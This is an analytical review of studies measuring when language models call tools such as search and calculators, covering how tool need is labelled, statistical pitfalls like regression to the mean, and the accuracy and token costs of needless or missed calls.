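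GPT-5's lead also warrants some caution, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce the reference solutions and kept only tasks on which its tool use matched the label. They acknowledge that this may bias the results for GPT-5. They also report that models with higher combined scores made fewer calls on internal tasks, with a correlation of −0.75, and present this as evidence that poor self-knowledge is wasteful. Part of that correlation is automatic, since any call on an internal task lowers the score.

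Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. Cheng and colleagues had four models say whether a tool was necessary before solving each problem. Compared with giving them the problem alone, this changed whether they called the tool on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues avoid this interference by using separate runs to test whether a model knows it needs a tool and whether it calls one. Even then, a model's answer to a direct question may be a poor guide to what causes its calls.

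### Difficulty set in advance

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also sets difficulty before testing, but in graded levels. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. Six test computation, six test knowledge, and six test whether a model can carry out a procedure without mistakes. One environment in each group requires a chain of three calls, where the output of one is the input to the next.

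Every environment has three levels of difficulty. An easy computation is 235 × 48, and a hard one is the number of ways to choose 40 items from 80. Easy knowledge questions ask for facts such as the capital of France, while hard ones ask about invented people and events that can't be in any training data. An easy procedure is checking whether two meetings overlap, and a hard one is finding the free slots among ten or more meetings. Medium tasks are those that most models get right only some of the time. Each environment has 50 test tasks per level, which makes 2,700 in all. Sun and colleagues checked the levels by running every task without tools.

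The invented facts are the best feature of this design. Every current and future model needs the tool for them, and a lucky run can't make the tool look unnecessary. But the design is less realistic because When2Tool's tools hold the missing answer, whereas a web search for an obscure fact may find nothing. The need for a tool at the other levels will also change as models improve. Li and colleagues expect the same of their own labels, since a later model may be able to do alone what now requires a tool.

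To train a classifier that predicts need, Sun and colleagues also had to label each task for each model. They made the model answer without tools and counted the tool as necessary if the answer was wrong. One run is enough for an invented fact, but if a model gets a medium task right half the time, a second run would contradict the first label half the time.

### Ten runs without a tool

Cheng and colleagues reduced the role of luck by running each model ten times on each question without tools. They counted the tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong, and unnecessary otherwise. They tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to sums of up to 39 one-digit numbers, and on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common falsehoods. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes answers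 vary between runs.

Each model then answered once more with a calculator or a search tool available. Its choice to call the tool or answer directly disagreed with the label on 27% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions, depending on the model.

These labels at least reflect what each model can do, but requiring ten correct answers out of ten is strict. A model with a 0.95 chance of answering a question correctly gets all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the question is labeled as needing a tool with probability 0.40. That probability would be 0.23 with five runs and 0.54 with fifteen, although the model's ability hasn't changed.

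Cheng and colleagues' own check shows this drift. As they went from five runs to ten and then fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26% to 32% and then 35%, and the share of factual questions rose from 23% to 28% and then 31%. They regard this as intended, because more runs set a stricter standard of reliability, and they say that their qualitative conclusions don't depend on the number of runs. However, their check covers only the share of questions that need a tool, not how often labels and calls disagree. The rule also has no natural stopping point, because with enough runs, any question that a model ever gets wrong would count as needing a tool.

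Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and it answers them all directly. Cheng and colleagues' method would label about 401 of the questions as needing a tool, which gives the model's decisions a 40% error rate, all of it apparent underuse. But the model would get only about 50 answers wrong, so even a perfect tool could raise its accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

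Zeng and colleagues use a much looser rule. They run a model eight times without tools and call a question simple if at least four answers are right, and complex otherwise. The next table treats "complex" as "needs a tool" and gives the probability that a question counts as needing a tool under each rule.

| Chance of a right answer alone | Sun: the single run is wrong | Cheng: any of ten runs is wrong | Zeng: fewer than four of eight runs are right |
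|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | under 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | under 0.001 |

Cheng and colleagues' rule almost always classifies a question with a 0.70 chance as needing the tool, while Zeng and colleagues' rule almost always classifies it as not needing the tool. If a model called a tool on many such questions, the first study would count most of those calls as needed and the second would count most of them as overuse. Rates of overuse and underuse therefore aren't comparable between studies that use different rules.

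None of these rules accounts for whether the tool would have helped. A search about a common misconception, for example, may return pages that repeat it.

### The same question with and without the tool

Wu and colleagues measure directly how much a tool helps by comparing each model's score when it has no tool to its score when it must call the tool. They also run each question a third time and let the model decide whether to call it, which shows whether the model called the tool when doing so would have raised its score.

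Wu and colleagues did this for seven models on six sets of questions. Three sets use web search: the 500 entities, 500 factual questions based on real users' requests, and 314 single-step questions split from BFCL's longer ones. The other three use a calculator, for word problems with large numbers, products of two to seven factors, and squares. Where an answer is either right or wrong, the tool counts as needed if the model gets the answer wrong without it. For the open-ended search tasks, a language model extracts and checks the claims in each answer, and the tool counts as needed if factuality is below 0.9 out of 1. They repeated the entity task with three other search providers and got consistent results.

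Forcing the call in one run matters because comparing "no tool" with "tool available" doesn't isolate the effect of calling. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple questions fell by 4.3 points when it had access to a code interpreter, but it made only 0.10 calls per question. For the calls alone to explain that fall, accuracy would have had to drop by at least 43 points on the questions where it made them. Offering a tool also changes the prompt, which is a likelier cause of much of the loss.

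Single paired runs have a weakness that may also have inflated GPT-5.5's hindsight score, which is that chance differences look like effects of the tool. Suppose a model has a 0.85 chance of answering every question correctly, with or without the tool, and the runs are independent. The tool adds nothing, but the paired results would look like this:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 72.25% |
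| Right only with the tool | 12.75% |
| Right only without the tool | 12.75% |
| Wrong both times | 2.25% |

12.75% of questions show positive utility. A hypothetical oracle that took the better result on each question would score 97.75%, nearly 13 points above the model's real ability. No rule for deciding when to call could gain any of those points, because nothing about a question predicts which run will be lucky.

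Wu and colleagues ran their open models at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation between identical runs. Some variation remains because the tool run has a different prompt, and a small change in wording can make a borderline answer right or wrong. The judge that scores open-ended answers can add more variation.

### How sorting creates gains and losses

The tool in the last example had no effect, but it appears to help where the model needs it and do harm where it doesn't if the questions are sorted by the result without the tool. Of the questions the model got wrong alone, 85% come out right with the tool, and of those it got right alone, 15% come out wrong.

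If questions are picked for unusually low scores, the model was probably just unlucky on some of them, and its scores on those tend to rise the next time. Scores tend to fall on questions picked for high scores, because some of those were lucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Any study that sorts questions by their no-tool scores and then measures change from those same scores will show some of it.

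Wu and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, follow this pattern. Search improved the model's answers for 44% of the 350 entities on which it needed help and worsened them for 32% of the other 150. Luck may account for some of both figures, but it can't easily explain the totals. The reported counts imply that search improved 154 answers and worsened 56, whereas a useless tool would have improved about as many as it worsened. Search helped this model overall, but the 32% may overstate how often it did harm.

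Zeng and colleagues' first experiment has the same problem. They sort questions into simple and complex by the model's scores on eight runs without the interpreter, then compare those same scores with eight runs in which the model may use it. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and the interpreter had no effect, the simple group would average 61% without it and the complex group 31%. Both groups would average 50% with it, so the interpreter would appear to lower the simple group's score by 11 points and raise the complex group's by 19.

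In practice the effect must be smaller, because the chance of a correct answer was far from 50% for most of the questions. A question that a model answers correctly 90% of the time would end up in the complex group only about once in 2,300 attempts. Luck can explain only a modest part of Gemini 3's rise from 12% to 63% on complex questions.

Combining the two groups removes the effect of sorting. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 85.2% without the tool to 83.0% with it, because an 11-point loss on simple questions slightly outweighed a 51-point gain on complex ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. By the same calculation, access to the tool lowered accuracy on this test for 13 of the 15 models whose group sizes Zeng and colleagues report. Only the split between simple and complex questions is in doubt.

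The calculation also gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of only 36% without tools on these grade-school problems, compared with 77% for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller and older model. Arithmetic ability is unlikely to explain the difference. The scoring software may have been unable to read the format of Haiku's answers, for example, and a need label counts that as a gap in the model's ability.

Zeng and colleagues' second experiment largely avoids the sorting problem. They ran each question 1,024 times without tools, which in most cases estimates a model's accuracy on that question to within about three percentage points. They then grouped questions by that estimate and compared it with the model's accuracy over eight runs with the tool. Tools still lowered accuracy on questions that the models usually got right alone. For Qwen3-8B, the losses began at a no-tool accuracy of about 0.8.

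### Repeated runs, fresh samples and stated costs

Repeated runs help if researchers use them to estimate how often a model is right. If the model's true chance of answering a question correctly is 0.85, the typical error of the estimate is 11 points after ten runs, 4 points after a hundred and 1 point after 1,024. More runs don't help with a rule that requires every answer to be correct, because they only make the rule stricter. Repeated runs can also require a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues' second experiment used about 1.4 million no-tool answers per model.

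Regression to the mean takes less work to correct. Researchers can sort questions with one set of no-tool runs and measure the change from another. In the even-chance example, fresh no-tool runs would average 50% in both groups, so the false loss and gain would disappear. Zeng and colleagues could use four of their existing eight runs to sort and the other four to compare. Some questions would still be in the wrong group, but luck in the sorting runs would no longer be counted as an effect of the tool.

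The same remedy works for the hindsight oracle. If the oracle chooses between tool and no tool using one pair of runs and is scored on another, it gets 85% in the earlier example instead of 97.75%. Researchers can also compare two sets of no-tool runs as if one of them had used a tool. Any utility that appears in that comparison is noise, so a real tool's utility has to exceed it.

Neither remedy establishes how reliable a model must be to answer without the tool. Under the value-of-information rule, the required reliability depends on the cost of a call and the value of a right answer, so a need label that omits both can't suit every use. Publishing each question's success rates with and without the tool, and the number of runs behind them, is more useful because developers can then apply their own costs.

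## How often do models call tools they do not need, and what does it cost?

Models often call tools on questions they can answer alone, but the rate varies widely by model. In one test on easy arithmetic problems, GLM-4.6 made 9 calls per hundred questions and ReTool-32B made 309. Many such calls only waste time and money, but others turn right answers into wrong ones. Some models also do worse when a tool is available, even if they hardly ever call it. The newest model in the tests below is an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, so later models may behave differently.

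### Calls on easy questions

Zeng and colleagues gave 16 models a Python interpreter and let them decide when to run code on GSM8K's 1,319 word problems. Simple problems, as before, are those that a model solved at least half the time without tools. Their main figure, 0.93 calls per simple problem, is roughly the mean of three group averages: 0.53 for six large models they ran through online services, 0.86 for six general open models, and 1.42 for four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. Counting all 16 models equally gives 0.87, or 0.73 without ReTool-32B.

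The table shows eight of the models. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Calls per simple question | Calls per complex question | Simple questions, no tool | Simple questions, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0 | 86.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99.3 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.47 | 1.58 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
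| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 88.6 | 39.4 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 1.83 | 89.9 | 96.9 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98.1 | 91.8 |

The number of calls barely changed with the difficulty of the question. The group averages were 0.05 to 0.15 calls higher on complex questions than on simple ones, and three models in the table made fewer calls on complex questions.

Accuracy on simple questions fell for 14 of the 16 models when they had the interpreter, though lucky no-tool runs inflate these losses a little, as the last section explains. Claude Haiku 4.5's small gain is weak evidence that the interpreter helps, because only 360 questions counted as simple for it and its low scores without tools may reflect a scoring fault. SimpleTIR-7B, whose developers filtered out training runs that contained useless steps, gained seven points while still making more than one call per question.

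The number of tool calls is a poor predictor of how many points a model loses. Qwen2.5-32B made 1.47 calls per simple question and lost 1.5 points, while Llama-3.2-3B made half as many calls and lost 49 points.

A model that called tools according to need would make fewer calls on questions it could answer more reliably alone. Zeng and colleagues looked for this pattern using success rates from 1,024 runs per question without tools, but didn't find it consistently in any range of difficulty. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, more than on questions it nearly always got wrong. However, the same model averaged only 0.56 calls per simple question in the first experiment, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The lack of a consistent relationship between calls and ability is better supported than any particular call rate.

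The results on harder problems are hard to trust. On 50 problems from the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 52.3% when it had the interpreter, averaging 1.33 calls per problem. A model that solves nearly every problem unaided shouldn't fail half of them because it can run Python. Aborted runs or answers that the scoring software couldn't read may explain more of the drop than bad calls do.

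Overuse also appears when the tools are more varied. Sun and colleagues ran their When2Tool benchmark with a neutral prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged tool use. On the 750 easy tasks that need at most one call, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls, or almost two per task. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Across all 2,250 tasks that need at most one call, easy and hard, the six models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls.

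These totals don't show how many calls were useless, since a weak model can fail a task that is easy for most models. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Llama-3.3-70B made about 0.51 fewer calls per easy task and its accuracy rose by about 1.6 points, so the calls it dropped probably weren't helping. Under the same prompt, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on easy tasks fell at a rate of 17 points for each reduction of one call per task, so many of its calls were evidently useful.

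The clearest case of overuse comes from the calculator tests of Wu and colleagues. GPT-5.5 multiplied two to seven short numbers correctly 99% of the time without a calculator, so the calculator could have helped with at most 1% of these products, yet the model called it on 66%. GPT-OSS-120B called it on 61%, but it was right only 90% of the time alone, and its calls removed practically every error. When a calculator is free and always works, calling it too often does little harm, and a model that tried to make fewer calls could easily lose more than it gained.

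Some calls can't help because the tool doesn't fit the question. Zeng and colleagues tested models on the part of BFCL in which every available tool is irrelevant. The leading models made a call anyway in 19.8% of cases and the open models in 37.5%.

### Searches that leave the score where it was

Wu and colleagues' task of describing 500 entities is closer to ordinary use, because the entities come from real chat logs and 238 of them have no Wikipedia page. The next table gives each model's average factuality, the share of its claims that a second model could confirm online.

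| Model | No search | Model decides | Share of entities searched when the model decides | Always search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.83 |

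GPT-5.5 searched for about 160 entities, and its average score didn't change. The earlier hindsight score of 0.94 suggests that individual answers did, so the searches seem to have hurt some answers about as much as they helped others.

The open models have much more to gain from searching. Always searching raised their scores by 0.11 to 0.20, so Gemma3-27B and Llama-3.2-3B did fairly well by searching almost every time, which takes little judgement. Qwen3-30B-A3B came within 0.01 of its always-search score with 44% fewer searches. Mistral-3.1-24B never searched, which lowered its score by 0.13.

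Wu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers into three bands by factuality: below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.9, and above 0.9. The figures in the last section, 44% of entities improved where the model needed help and 32% worsened where it didn't, are based on moves between these bands. For 58% of all entities the band stayed the same, and Wu and colleagues call searching for these often redundant. But the middle band is so wide that an answer could improve from 0.2 to 0.8 without leaving it. Some of the 32% may also have worsened only slightly, from just above 0.9 to just below it, since 45 of the 48 answers that fell out of the top band landed in the middle one.

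Search did less harm by other measures. A second model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for completeness and for relevance. Of the answers that scored 5 without search, 11.4% scored lower for completeness and 8.5% scored lower for relevance when search was used.

Forced search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 57% on 314 short factual questions from BFCL, but this drop probably overstates the harm. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 65% on the same questions with forced search, so poor search results alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 did worse. Wu and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, and their judge marked hedged answers as wrong. Either rule may have hurt GPT-5.5 more than Llama. Some questions, such as who is the richest billionaire in China, also have answers that change, so a correct new answer could have disagreed with an old answer key.

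### Searching for answers that don't exist

A search is also wasted when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Some rest on a false premise, such as one asking how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out an essential detail, such as one asking for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the American state. The right response to all of these is to abstain, which here includes asking what the user meant or pointing out the false premise.

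The other half are answerable questions that Xie and colleagues matched to the first half for topic and length, so a model can't use either to tell the two halves apart. Nine models answered all the questions twice, once from memory and once with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 84 out of 100.

The table gives the averages for the nine models, in percent.

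| Type of question | Answered correctly, no search | Answered correctly, with search | Abstained correctly, no search | Abstained correctly, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Missing context | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| All | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

The first two columns of figures cover the answerable questions matched to each type, and the last two cover the unanswerable ones. With search, the share of answerable questions that the models answered rose by 13.3 percentage points, and the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined fell by 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, relative to the scores without search.

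Most of the drop in correct abstentions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell by an average of 2.5 points, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. (The nine individual scores without search average 53.6, not the 54.7 in the table.) Search seems to make most models a little more willing to answer unanswerable questions, but the effect on a typical model is much smaller than the headline figure.

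Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what people ask. Suppose a correct answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, and a share u of questions is unanswerable. By the published averages, search changes the total share of correct responses by

13.3(1 − u) − 7.0u

percentage points, which is positive as long as u is below about 66%. If losing a correct abstention is twice as bad as losing a correct answer, because the user gets a confident falsehood, the limit falls to 49%. Few applications receive that many unanswerable questions. Always having search available is therefore better on average than never having it, and the waste lies in failing to separate the two kinds of question.

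### Tokens per correct response

To put a price on this waste, Xie and colleagues introduce *tokens per correctness*. It is the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones, counting a correct abstention as correct. The cost of one response is

g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it takes as input, including retrieved text, and s is the number of searches. The weights convert all three into generated tokens. Input tokens get a weight of a quarter because GPT-4o-mini's prices are $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million generated ones.

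The weight of 500 for a search appears to be an error. At the prices Xie and colleagues quote, a search costs half a cent ($5 per thousand), as much as about 8,300 generated tokens ($0.60 per million), so their measure greatly understates the cost of searching.

Even with the low weight, search doubled the average number of tokens per correct response, from 382 to 765. For GPT-4o-mini, the number rose from 176 to 828. GPT-4o-mini made 0.83 searches per question on the questions it handled correctly. If it searched at that rate on every question, the search fees would be about 0.4 cents per question. Search raised its share of correct responses by 4.2 percentage points, so each additional correct response would cost about ten cents in fees. Many questions are worth that price, but a company handling millions of casual ones might not find it worthwhile.

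Xie and colleagues also varied the number of searches that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make on each question.

| Maximum searches | Correct responses (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80 | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first three searches. Beyond that, the share of correct responses changes by less than a percentage point, which could be chance, while the cost roughly doubles. Within that share, accuracy on answerable questions keeps rising until a limit of about seven searches, while correct abstention falls from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19.

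The shape of this curve is more reliable than its absolute values. On the curve, o4-mini used 7,490 tokens per correct response with a limit of nine searches, but in the main experiment, with a limit of ten, it used 1,020.

To count unnecessary searches, Xie and colleagues took each correct response, cut the model's sequence of searches short at every possible point, made it answer from what it had so far, and recorded the smallest number of searches that gave a correct response. On average, six models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess, at 85%, and Mistral-Small-24B the smallest, at 43%.

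The percentage makes the searching look more wasteful than the counts do, since the excess is about one search for every four questions. The percentage may also be too high, because taking the smallest number of searches that ever works gives credit for lucky guesses, as a hindsight oracle does. But the calculation leaves out questions the models got wrong, which may be where they search longest. For most models, answering an unanswerable question cost the most.

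Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its tokens per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, with almost no benefit on this test. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point, and its correct abstention rate fell by 1.2 points. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper reasoning encourages over-searching, but tokens per correct response include reasoning tokens, so the figure would rise even if the number of searches stayed the same. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which carries out long investigations, used 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search, although most of the questions can be answered in a sentence.

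### Why one call costs more than one call

The fee for a search is only part of its cost, because the model has to process the conversation again after each result. Suppose the opening prompt has 1,000 tokens and every call adds another 1,000, counting the query and the result. A direct answer takes 1,000 tokens of input. One call takes 3,000 in total, since the model processes 1,000 tokens before the call and 2,000 after it. Four calls take 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000, or 15,000. In general, with an opening prompt of p tokens and n calls that each add r tokens, the total input is

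(n + 1)p + r · n(n + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so needless calls early in a long task add computation to every later step. Providers can reduce this by caching the model's computations for text it has already processed, but they can't eliminate it.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, measured this growth in a system where Qwen3-8B called search, code and file tools itself. With written reasoning on, it used an average of 19,500 tokens per question. A system that passed a short summary from step to step instead of the whole history used 43% fewer. Without written reasoning, the first system took 21.8 seconds per question. The version with summaries, which also handed the tool calls to separate helper models, took 7.9 seconds.

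### How a call makes an answer worse

A tool call can make an answer worse even when everything it returns is true. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and every claim it made was correct. With search, it retrieved pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and Sky Blue FC, a women's team in New Jersey. It then wrote about the two teams instead, and its factuality fell to 0.58. The pages were real and matched the words of the query, but the model was wrong to abandon its original, sound interpretation of the question because of them.

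Retrieved pages can make an unanswerable question seem answerable. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort retrieved documents into those that appeared to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. When all the documents for an unanswerable question appeared to support an answer, six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them suggested there was no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the documents suggested there was no answer, since people seldom write that something is unknown. For example, they write about who won past World Cups, but rarely that the winner of a future one is not yet known.

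This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents, because the questions also differ. A question that turns up only warnings may be one that any model would identify as unanswerable. Still, the gap is very large, and it is consistent with the earlier ToolGate result, where a single false line of tool output overrode what models could see.

Bad sources can also make models search more. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of other web pages, the number of tokens per correct response rose from 733 to 2,607. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.3 points and abstention hardly changed. The models seem to have kept searching when the results were useless, then given much the same responses. Live web search gave the best accuracy on answerable questions, 72.3%, and the worst abstention, 46.5%.

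Żywot and colleagues found that the same tool access helped on one test and hurt on another. Giving Qwen3-8B direct use of its tools raised its score from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They attribute the drop to retrieved text overriding correct knowledge, though they didn't test that separately. The five-point drop alone could be chance, but GPQA scores also fell for the larger Qwen3-32B, and for both models when they reasoned in writing first. The smallest drop was one percentage point, for Qwen3-32B with reasoning.

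Even a reliable tool can lower a model's accuracy if the model gives it bad input. The calculator in Wu and colleagues' tests never makes an arithmetic error, and several models reached 100% on the short products with it. Llama-3.2-3B, however, got 17% of them right without the calculator and none with it. On word problems with large numbers, forced calculator use cut Mistral-3.1-24B's accuracy from 52% to 28%. These models had to turn the problem into a valid expression, put it in the required format and use the result correctly. A failure at any step lost an answer they might have reached in ordinary text.

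Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on unanswerable questions, each preceded by up to eight others. When the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on the final one, apparently because it continued the pattern of finding answers. When they were unanswerable, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. The cost per correct response rose with conversation length in every case.

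### A tool that does harm without a call

All the harms so far occur only when the model calls a tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found a large loss, most of which occurs without a call. They wrote 500 questions in ten subjects that models can easily answer from memory, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Each model answered every question once with no tool available and once with a tool from the same subject that couldn't supply the answer. For example, the tool for questions about the atmosphere reported current weather. The prompt didn't tell the models whether to use the tool.

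Without a tool, the six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly. With the unnecessary tool on offer, they answered 63.5%.

| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, unnecessary tool available (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
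| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 380 correct answers but called the tool only 39 times, so calls can explain at most about a tenth of the loss. In the other cases, it failed without calling the tool. For example, it could name the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool's description as a description of its own job.

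Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, called the useless tool on 76% of questions, often enough for needless calls to account for its entire loss. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool on 16% of questions and still got all 500 right, so needless calls don't necessarily reduce accuracy.

Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition, and their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested. Neither problem could plausibly explain why four models lost 34 to 76 points while the other two were unaffected. A more serious limit is that the tools were chosen to be closely related to the questions, and the losses were greatest where they were most closely related. When the tool computed definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one, the median model answered only 37% correctly, compared with 91% on questions about units of measurement. An application that offers a dozen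 varied tools may not make the job seem as narrow.

This finding makes it more plausible that just offering GPT-5.2 the interpreter caused much of its loss on GSM8K. Its few calls could explain the whole loss only if they spoiled more than 40% of the answers in which it made them, and Paturi and colleagues show that a tool can cause larger losses just by being available. It is unknown whether GPT-5.2 lost answers in the same way, since a Python interpreter is at least relevant to arithmetic. Such losses don't show up in a benchmark that checks only whether a model refrains from calling an irrelevant tool. Flash-Lite would get an excellent score on it despite failing three questions in four.

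A successful tool call earlier in the conversation had mixed effects. Of the 1,056 answers that became wrong when the tool was made available, 410 became correct again after the models had first used it on a suitable question. However, another 232 answers that had stayed correct with the tool available then became wrong. Llama 3.3 70B improved the most, from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro got slightly worse.

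Adding one sentence to the system message about the scope of the model's tools helped more, raising Flash-Lite's accuracy from 23.4% to 64.4%. The largest gain for any model was 45.6 points. The models already had the knowledge they needed. The added sentence also made them somewhat less likely to call the tool on questions that required it.

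## How often do models fail to call a tool they need?

Cheng and colleagues tested four small open models and found that they skipped between 24% and 75% of the tool calls they needed, depending on the model and the kind of question. Larger models rarely miss a call when the need is obvious. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 94% for acting on tasks in which every step required an outside tool. Larger models do miss calls when the need is less obvious, such as when a question looks like one they might know the answer to.

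### Calls made and calls missed

Cheng and colleagues gave the models a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 TruthfulQA questions. They counted a tool as needed if the model got any of ten answers wrong without it. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts of questions by whether the tool was needed and whether the model called it. "Mismatch" is the share of all questions on which the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed.

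| Model and test | Questions that needed the tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 578 | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 834 | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 1,623 | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 2,085 | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 215 | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 256 | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
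| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 228 | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 222 | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

A model that called the tool exactly when it needed to would show 100% and 0% in the two middle columns, and one whose calls were unrelated to need would show the same figure in both. Most of these models are closer to the second case. On arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B did even worse, calling the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on problems it couldn't. With about 2,000 problems in each group, this is unlikely to be chance. One guess is that the model may have been reacting to how hard a problem looked, since the test includes long sums of one-digit numbers, which look easy but are easy to get wrong.

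The mismatch figure counts needless and missed calls together. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar mismatch rates on arithmetic, but Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calls (1,526, compared with 140 missed), while Llama-3.1-8B mostly missed calls it needed (1,204, compared with 335 needless).

The same model can also make too many calls on one test and too few on another. Qwen3-8B made more needless calls than it missed on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it missed 146 calls and made 108 needless ones. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with 581 missed calls and 481 needless ones on arithmetic, and 153 missed and 189 needless on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues conclude that no uniform bias towards or against calling can explain the errors. Making Qwen3-8B more reluctant to call any tool would reduce its needless calculator calls, but it would also make it skip more of the searches it needs.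 The two tests differ in both tools and questions, so the models may be responding to the tool on offer rather than to the subject.

The strict label counts a problem as needing the tool even if the model rarely gets it wrong, so rare slips account for part of these counts. If they accounted for all of them, doubling the number of runs would nearly double the counts. For Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, going from five runs to ten raised the share of problems labelled as needing the tool from 46.7% to 52.1%, so the model must get many of them wrong fairly often. The share for Qwen3-8B rose from 10.2% to 14.4%, which suggests that rare slips make up more of its total.

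### When a call would have helped

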